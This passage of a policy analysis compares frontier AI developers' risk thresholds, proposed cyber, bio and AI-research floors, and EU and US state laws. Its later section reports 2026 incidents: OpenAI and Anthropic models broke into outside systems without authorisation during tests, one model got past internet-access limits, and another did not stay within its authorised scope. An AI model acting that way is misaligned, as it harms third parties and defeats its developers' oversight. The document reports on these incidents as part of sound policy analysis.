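|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Dollars of expected harm a year | A proposed floor, based on a simulated attack |
| Biological weapons | Expected casualties | No defensible floor yet |
| Automated AI research | Rate of AI progress | A proposed floor of five times the past rate for three months |

### The cyber floor

The proposed cyber floor uses the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model needs stronger safeguards once the rate at which it completes the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. Testers must fix the number of attempts in advance and give the model 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails in testing might succeed for an attacker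 who uses more tokens.

Anterola and colleagues did not want one lucky or unlucky attempt to decide the matter, so they framed the rule in terms of a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. The floor applies if the lower end of this range, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method, is above zero. For a single success in n attempts, at the usual 95% level, the lower bound L satisfies:

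1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025

With one success in ten attempts, L is about 0.0025, which is above zero, so the floor applies. It also applies with one success in a thousand attempts, but not with zero successes, because L is then exactly zero. The rule is therefore equivalent to "at least one success", and the confidence interval is unnecessary.

The verdict still rests on one round of attempts, so it depends partly on chance. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Testers would reach different verdicts on two identical models of this kind 48% of the time. The verdict also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the proposal does not specify. A model with a true rate of 1% would trigger the floor about 10% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred.

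"At least one success" may still be a sensible rule. Nobody completes a 32-step attack by guessing, so one genuine completion shows that the model has the ability. No model had managed it before 2026, and a company would find it harder to dispute a first success than a cut-off of, say, 5%. If those are the reasons for the rule, it should include them.

A possible repair is to require the lower bound to exceed some minimum. The table shows what this would mean with ten attempts.

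| Lower bound must exceed | Successes needed | Chance of triggering at a true rate of 5% | Chance of triggering at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 1% | 2 | 9% | 62% |
| 5% | 3 | 1% | 32% |

The repair reduces false alarms but misses more of the dangerous models. With a 5% minimum, the floor would usually miss a model that succeeds one time in five. Running more attempts solves much of this problem. In forty attempts, the same minimum would require six successes, and the floor would catch that model 84% of the time. The repair also makes small discrepancies important. With a 5% minimum, though not with a 1% minimum, GPT-5.5's verdict would depend, for instance, on whether it completed the attack two or three times in ten.

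Any rule based on the lower bound gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. A more cautious rule would use the upper bound and require safeguards until the developer showed that the success rate was low. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. To show that the rate was below 5%, a model would have to fail 72 times in a row. The upper-bound rule is closer to the precautionary approach that the companies took to biology in 2025.

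Under either version of the floor, one shared test could have covered both Mythos Preview (on its later score) and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when only OpenAI had a cyber threshold in its main framework. Both companies would have learned from the floor that they needed stronger safeguards, but not which ones. Anterola and colleagues present the floor as a minimum trigger and leave the release decision to a fuller assessment.

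### How much access is too much?

The same paper estimates that, for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. Keeping it below $500 million would require a cut to 0.74%.

Both figures come from dividing the limit by $67.9 billion, the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate public access would add each year. To reach this total, they split about $500 billion of annual cybercrime among ten pathways and estimate AI's effect on each. For phishing, they estimate $19.2 billion of added harm, assuming 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts, and $10,000 of harm per success.

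The paper calls these inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning the authors chose them as plausible starting values. The authors also chose the baseline figures for the ten pathways so that they would total $500 billion. The paper cites no source for the multipliers for different types of release either.

| Type of release | Estimated added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
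| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The estimate for vetted customers is below $1 billion because the multipliers assume that vetting works extremely well. If exposure were slightly more than three times as high as assumed, the estimate would exceed the limit. Anterola and colleagues accept this and treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test rather than evidence that any company meets it.

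The $67.9 billion estimate could be too low or too high. It counts only the harm from extra attempts, although the paper's general equation also includes harm from existing criminals becoming more successful. If existing criminals reached the same success rates as the newcomers on the six less sophisticated pathways, the same inputs would give about $164 billion. The estimate could be too high because the paper assumes that 60% of the added attacks on large companies succeed, based on Mythos Preview completing the simulation in six of ten attempts. Multiplying the chances of completing each stage gives 8.4% instead, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The paper acknowledges this sevenfold gap but does not resolve it.

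The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which is probably greatest against common crimes such as phishing. But even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain. The paper's only strong claim is that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm, which holds in every version of the estimate above.

However, $1 billion a year is a very low limit compared with $500 billion of cybercrime. Anything that increased cybercrime by 0.2% would reach it, and a good translation tool might do that. SB 53 also applies this figure to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from low-skill attacks, none of which comes close to $1 billion.

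Counting single incidents gives a very different result. Only two of the ten pathways cause more than $1 billion of harm per successful attack on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and the compromise of systems on a national scale. With the paper's inputs, public access would add one successful attack of these kinds about every 380 years to a baseline of about seven a year. This estimate leaves out unusually damaging attacks on the other pathways. The same model is therefore either 68 times over the limit or barely relevant to it, depending on the unit. Anterola and colleagues say they use $1 billion only as a rough reference. The 1.5% and 0.74% figures are not legal compliance targets, although they look like them.

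The harm estimate also gives little support to the cyber floor. The estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because almost all of that harm comes from crimes that do not require the ability to complete it. A $1 billion limit would therefore require safeguards long before a model reached the floor. The authors say that their floor does not depend on the dollar figures. This makes the floor more robust, but it also means that they did not derive it from an acceptable level of harm, and deriving it that way was the original appeal of the method.

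### Why biology has no floor

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. The evidence that it helps is much weaker for the stages that depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill.

They argue that large gains in information may make little difference while the practical stages remain very difficult, which is right about the absolute risk but not about the relative change. If AI triples the chance of completing any one stage, it triples the chance that the whole attack succeeds, even if that chance remains small. The practical stages matter more mainly because their success rates have more room to rise. Improving a stage that people already complete 90% of the time can raise the overall chance by at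 most a ninth, whereas improving one they complete 1% of the time could raise it a hundredfold.

The calculation cannot produce a threshold without these probabilities, which nobody has. Researchers can check assumptions about cybercrime against breach reports and insurance claims, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check against. No test combines coverage of the whole process, room for models to improve, and validation across companies.

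Each existing study supplies part of the evidence. RAND compared attack plans written with and without AI models in a controlled study and found no significant difference, but it scored whole plans rather than separate stages. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants' scores improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so all of these differences may be due to chance.

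Anterola and colleagues describe what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a computer would run many simulations with values drawn from their estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset increase in the chance of a successful attack, such as a doubling, and if the gains were concentrated in the practical stages. A 10% chance of a doubling could therefore be enough. This rule is much more cautious than the one for cyber, which applies only after a model succeeds, and the paper does not explain why the two should differ. The difference may be justified, because waiting for a demonstrated success is far less acceptable with biological weapons.

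### The AI research floor

For automated AI research, there is no single kind of attack whose harm anyone could estimate, so Anterola and colleagues look for a sudden break in the rate of progress instead. They start by measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Then they calculate how fast a company's models improved during a fixed past period, such as 2024. The period has to be fixed, because a baseline that kept moving would absorb a gradual acceleration and might never show a break. Finally, they compare the company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

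new rate = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. A model crosses the floor if the new rate is at least five times the old one and the two releases are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the comparison uses an older model instead of the previous one.

The paper applies the test to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. The score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The old rate, calculated from two models released in 2024 and early 2025, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. The authors read the scores off a chart, but an error of one point in every score would still leave the ratio between about 2.1 and 3.4.

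The floor is easy to apply and is the only one of the three that an outsider with the scores and dates could check today. It is also lenient, since a ratio of 2.66 is above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, although Anthropic also asks whether AI caused the acceleration and whether a year's total progress will double.

Anterola and colleagues argue that the two standards are equivalent because progress at twice the normal rate for a year produces one extra year of progress, as does five times the normal rate for three months. The equivalence holds only for those exact durations. If a company progressed at four times its old rate for a year, it would gain three extra years without ever crossing the floor. A rule based on the amount of extra progress would avoid this problem. By that measure, Mythos Preview had gained about seven months over Opus 4.5, still short of a year.

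Companies could also avoid the floor by delaying a release. Suppose a new model scores 21 points higher than its predecessor and is ready 90 days after it, which is 5.2 times the old rate of progress. If the company waits another 30 days to release the model, the measured rate falls to 3.9 times the old one. Meanwhile, its researchers can use the model, which is the situation the threshold is supposed to detect. The authors would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available internally, but companies do not always publish it.

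The test also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration. A company that bought far more computing power might cross the floor without automating any research. Anterola and colleagues argue that very fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. That is reasonable, but it makes the test a threshold for fast progress rather than for automated research.

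### Bayesian networks

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed estimating cyber risk more flexibly with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others.

Their main illustration is phishing, where the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. A simplified version with invented numbers might use two variables:

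| AI-written messages | Email filters | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Expert quality | Strong | 10% |
| Expert quality | Weak | 50% |
| Ordinary quality | Strong | 2% |
| Ordinary quality | Weak | 20% |

Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes at expert level and an 80% chance that a company's filters are strong. The chance that the employee opens the email is then about 9%. If a test shows that the model does write at expert level, the chance rises to 18%. If the company then improves its filters so that they are strong 95% of the time, the chance falls from 18% to 12%. If the threshold were 15%, the test result would raise the estimated risk above it, and the better filters would bring the risk back below it.

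The network can therefore include defences, which Anterola and colleagues set to zero. It can also represent attacks that depend on one another, such as the theft of passwords that criminals later use for ransomware. It would let researchers see which assumption affects the result most, and so where better evidence would be most useful. Engineers already use such networks for events with few past cases to learn from, such as ship collisions and chemical accidents.

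But someone still has to supply the numbers. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on 54% of automated, personalised phishing messages, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. These rates don't clearly indicate how likely a different model would be to succeed against employees of a company with good filters. Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. They describe a way to build thresholds but don't propose a threshold. Two developers could both use Bayesian networks and still disagree as much as before if they relied on different expert opinions.

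### Why capability thresholds remain in use

The estimates above support the Frontier Model Forum's argument that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Any tester with the right equipment can repeat a simulated attack, but nobody can repeat a year of cybercrime with and without a particular model. Developers also lack some of the information needed to estimate risk. They know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments know more about how many people want to carry out attacks and what resources those people have.

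Capability thresholds can be numerical too. Magic's cyber threshold includes a tenfold drop in the cost for an expert attacker to discover new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed this figure. Companies could agree on such a number without agreeing on how much harm would follow.

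The disadvantage is that a threshold can be easy to measure and still be in the wrong place. A company that picks a tenfold fall in cost over a threefold one is assuming something about risk, even if it never states the assumption. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after release. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model does more than 400 times as much harm when its weights are open as when only vetted customers can use it. The exact ratio means little, but a threshold that ignored the difference would miss a large part of the risk.

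For now, calculations seem best used to expose and challenge the assumptions behind capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and not to decide releases. The simulated attack and the progress test are already usable as common measurements if developers fix the number of attempts and the relevant dates, but the dollar figures are not.

Even with better data, developers could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Developers could also apply the same limit differently. If one applied a $1 billion limit to each of ten kinds of attack and another applied it to all ten combined, the first could accept ten times as much harm. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies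 to experiment with risk thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them, because most of the people who bear the risk do not profit from the models.

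## What laws and codes require the frameworks to contain

Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, but so far regulators have left this decision to the companies. A law can require a company to have thresholds, to follow the thresholds it has, or to set them at a given level. Only the third requirement would give every developer the same thresholds. The European Union's code of practice and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois impose the first two to varying degrees, but none imposes the third.

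| Text | Start of framework duties | Having thresholds | Following them | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Measurable tiers based on capability | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Company decides and justifies |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Yes; penalty up to $1 million | Company decides |
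| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, "in detail" | Yes; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Company decides |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | The same as California | Yes; up to $1 million, then $3 million, with yearly audits | Company decides |

The laws use numerical thresholds for computing power to determine which developers have to comply. The state laws' framework duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Anyone with the training records can check how much computing power was used, but that amount is a poor measure of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

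### Measurable tiers in the European code

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own text in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

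The main provision on thresholds is Measure 4.1, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in an unofficial copy. For each systemic risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the company may use other criteria, unless the risk is one the Code specifies.

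The requirement that tiers be measurable is the hardest for existing frameworks to meet. A tier that begins when 30% of novices complete a certain laboratory task is clearly measurable. OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is less clearly measurable, because two competent testers could see the same results and disagree about whether the model had provided such assistance.

The Code requires each tier to describe capabilities, though a company may add estimates of risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold instead depends on additional expected harm. The company could probably comply by writing down the minimum capabilities that its early warning evaluations already test for.

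The condition about an unreached tier affects OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical, the company's highest cyber level. To satisfy Measure 4.1 for that model, OpenAI needs a cyber tier above Critical in whatever framework it gives the EU. The condition ensures that a company always has another threshold to watch for. The Code also requires each company to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

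The Code also requires companies to apply a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but it leaves the size of the margin to the company. Suppose a tier begins at a 30% success rate and a new model scores 26%. If users of earlier models typically raised such scores by six points after release, the new model could reach 32%, so a company with a sensible margin would treat the tier as reached.

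Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall it. This resembles the general commitment that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic is still bound by a version of that commitment in Europe, although it decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

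CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in fixing the tiers beforehand because companies then cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. A company could still loosen a tier before a launch by updating its framework, but it would have to record how and why in a changelog.

The Code also requires companies to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Companies publish a summary "as necessary", and the public may see only that. The AI Office should therefore be able to compare thresholds in more detail than any outside reviewer can.

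### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

The list in European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as it stood in September 2026, includes most of the leading Western developers:

| Developer | Position on the Code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Mistral AI | Signed in full |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
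| Meta | Declined to sign |
| NVIDIA, G42, Naver, Magic | Not on the list |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | Not on the list |

xAI left out the chapters on transparency and copyright, so for thresholds its signature counts as much as anyone's. Mistral's position is odder. It signed the Code, but METR's undated index lists it among the companies that had not published a framework. Both can be true, since the Code requires a full framework for the AI Office and not necessarily for the public.

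Meta declined to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The AI Act still applies to Meta, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

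The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The Commission could use these powers to ask a company why its tier begins at 30% and not 10%, or to reject a tier as unmeasurable. If it did so consistently, its decisions could gradually create a shared standard that the text does not contain. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

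How closely the AI Office can examine developers' thresholds depends heavily on its staffing. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10²⁵ presumption might soon cover hundreds of models. If it does, the office will have less time to argue with each developer about where a threshold belongs.

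### The three state laws

California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not require the thresholds to be measurable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

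The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. A developer could therefore publish a threshold but withhold the test score that outsiders would need to check a model against it.

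New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's requirements. The main difference for thresholds is that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them, while California only requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. A court might find that a framework that satisfies California's law is not detailed enough for New York's.

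New York also has an office that could clarify the difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator. California has nothing similar. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change definitions such as "frontier model", but *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum) notes that the final version only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature. Even under the draft, the attorney general could have changed who has to comply, but not when a model is considered dangerous.

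Illinois also requires independent audits of these developers, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state to do so. One draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (from before final passage), would require a developer to hire an auditor each year. The developer could have no financial interest in the audit firm and could not tie the fee to the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish the report with appropriate redactions. An auditor could therefore find that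 a company ignored its cyber threshold, but would have no statutory basis for finding that the threshold was too high.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard. This is a fair description of the duties, because the clause on thresholds is almost identical in all three. But that clause refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the laws have harmonised the documentation requirements without making developers' thresholds any more alike.

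A common level could still enter these laws indirectly, because all three require the framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI published a cyber threshold and most developers adopted it, the others would at least have to explain publicly how they approach it. The EU Code goes further by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, so if one leading company shows that a method is workable, the others may have to match it.

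### What rivals' models count for

The American and European texts treat competitors' models differently. The state laws exclude from catastrophic risk any risk from information that people could already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer can disregard information that is also in a textbook, but not information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. The laws therefore set a common baseline close to the one Google DeepMind uses, a world without generative AI. The baseline applies only to information, not to other kinds of help, such as carrying out an attack.

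The EU Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. But this means that when one developer releases a very capable open-weight model, the Code no longer requires developers to protect the weights of weaker models. The exemption writes the idea of marginal risk into a regulatory text and, like other uses of that idea, could gradually lower standards.

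### One law, two cyber thresholds

Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the first section, both fall under SB 53. Alder's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on an undefended company network at least once in ten attempts. Birch's requires them only when a model can break into critical infrastructure that a security team is actively defending. Each company trains a model that completes the simulated attack in three of ten attempts but fails to break into the defended infrastructure.

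Alder declares that its model has crossed its threshold and limits access to vetted customers. Birch has an equally capable model but declares its own threshold not crossed, and sells the model to everyone. Neither has broken the law, because both have published a framework, described their thresholds, followed them, and accurately summarised the results, even though only Alder's model has strong safeguards.

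If Alder gives in to commercial pressure and also sells its model to everyone, without the safeguards it promised, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. Birch faces no penalty for doing the same thing with an equally dangerous model.

Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's Critical level for cyber has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and SB 53 does not require either company to add one. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a developer with no cyber threshold in any document would have trouble explaining how it assesses that risk. This may be why Anthropic covers cyber in its separate compliance framework after dropping it from its main policy.

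### Whether the frameworks changed

The timing of the revisions is some evidence of how companies responded to the new duties, but it cannot show why they made each change.

| Developer | Before the duties | After or as they began |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber under assessment, with no threshold; general commitment to pause | Cyber tiers in a separate compliance framework; cyber and the general commitment gone from the main policy |
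| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | The same framework, plus a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that matches its practices to legal requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Numerical benchmarks for cyber and an example of doubled AI progress | Both gone in September 2025; tracked levels for less severe harm added in April 2026 |
| xAI | Draft of February 2025, with specific capability thresholds | Final version of August 2025, without them and with "may" in place of many uses of "would" |

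Anthropic and OpenAI each responded mainly by writing a second document. These documents cover matters that the companies' older frameworks omit or define differently, so the law has probably made the companies' coverage of dangers more alike. The law has had less visible effect on the older frameworks, which still govern most of the verdicts in the companies' system cards.

Changes at Google DeepMind and xAI fit less well with the idea that the Code made thresholds more measurable. Google DeepMind removed the numbers from its framework in the month after the EU duties began, and xAI dropped its specific thresholds in about the same month it signed the safety chapter. Either company may have given the AI Office a more precise version. The Commission also acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement the Code fully.

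### The incentive to promise less

A duty to follow one's own framework makes specific promises legally riskier to break. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model with a success rate above 10% on a certain test. If it then releases one at 11%, it has broken the law. If it had written only that it "may consider" delaying such a release, the release would not have risked a penalty. Its lawyers will therefore tend to prefer the vaguer wording, and the example of Alder and Birch shows that the law can penalise the company with the stricter standard.

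Several revisions fit this argument. xAI's change from "would" to "may" fits it exactly, and Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The AI Safety Index panel also saw weaker pause commitments at other leading developers.

But the evidence that the law caused these changes is weak. xAI finished its revision before California enacted SB 53, though it may have anticipated the law. Anthropic did not cite the risk of penalties as a reason for its rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recorded weakened commitments in December 2025, before any state could penalise a company for breaking its framework.

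The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's framework duties cover, and far less for the leading developers. A company could incur several penalties, and the same review notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation, which may worry lawyers more than the amount does. Still, it would make little sense for a developer to weaken a valued public commitment only to avoid such a fine.

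Some of the new rules instead discourage vague thresholds and unexplained changes. In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, and the EU requires a changelog. The reviewers had complained that without such records outsiders could not tell a reasonable correction from a weakened commitment. A vague threshold might also fail the EU's requirement that thresholds be measurable or New York's requirement for detail. These rules make vagueness riskier only if regulators are willing to reject a framework because of it.

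A developer could also put only the minimum in the document it files for legal purposes and keep its more ambitious commitments in another. This would let it experiment with stricter thresholds without risking a fine, but those thresholds would be as voluntary as they were in 2023. A court might not accept this separation, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that definition could cover both documents. The law also bans misleading statements about managing such risk, wherever the company makes them.

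## Incidents, public criticism and political pressure

In 2026, AI developers faced pressure to change from others besides lawmakers. Several companies disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests, more than a thousand employees signed an open letter, and governments gathered the companies' leaders to endorse joint texts. Any of these events might have brought the developers' standards closer together. So much happened at once that the record cannot show what caused each change, but the dates rule out some explanations.

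### From the July breach to the autumn pauses

In July, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reported that its models had also entered outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and by the end of September it had described four such cases. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Other developers have not reported similar incidents, but this is weak evidence that their models behaved better, because a company finds these cases only if it looks for them.

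The frameworks were poorly prepared for such events, since OpenAI's and Meta's did not cover misaligned models as of December 2025. OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A safeguard that a developer switches on only above a certain level of capability fails when the developer underestimates the model.

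In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published after the Hugging Face breach became known, lists signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories' personal comments varied widely. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped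 in.

Some of the people responsible for safety at OpenAI left around the same time, including the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The article also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere in the company. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The departures show little about OpenAI's standards, since people leave companies for many reasons. They could still affect how OpenAI applies its thresholds, because interpreting words like "meaningful" depends heavily on the judgement of the people in those jobs.

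On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three proposals as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. Altman's promise is probably the clearest case in 2026 of one leading developer agreeing to copy a rival's stricter practice. Embedded evaluators could observe how each company applies its thresholds, but they would not make the thresholds the same.

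OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the second half of the year:

| Pause | Reason | Work affected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Concern about Astra's cyber abilities and a wider tightening of standards | Training to prepare models for deployment | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got past limits on internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
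| Anthropic, November | A precaution, which the company says had nothing to do with incidents | Early training of new advanced models | Six weeks |

The September figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and Anthropic's explanation from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The pauses show that both companies will delay some work for safety, but are poor evidence of a common standard because the companies stopped different work for different reasons and each decided for itself when to resume.

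OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the public waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. The decision involved some sacrifice and deserves credit, but it concerned the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold. A rival with an equally capable but better-behaved model would have had no reason to hold it back, and no shared test would have required a rival to withhold a model that behaved just as badly.

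### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company had concluded that the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safety measures were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach.

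Some of the new measures took effect immediately. OpenAI now runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It requires this monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This in effect sets a new threshold, defined by comparison with a particular OpenAI model. To apply it, Anthropic or Meta would first have to agree on how to compare their own models with Sol.

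OpenAI's new framework has taken longer, and the company does not appear to have published it by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. On 5 November, OpenAI rated a new model with the old levels, High and Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before external release.

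OpenAI has changed its practice but kept its April 2025 thresholds. It has moved closer to Google DeepMind and Anthropic in one respect, because it now wants written arguments about risk, which they already favoured. However, OpenAI wants an argument before training continues, while Google DeepMind mainly requires one before release. The companies also haven't agreed on how strong such an argument must be.

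### The White House Accord

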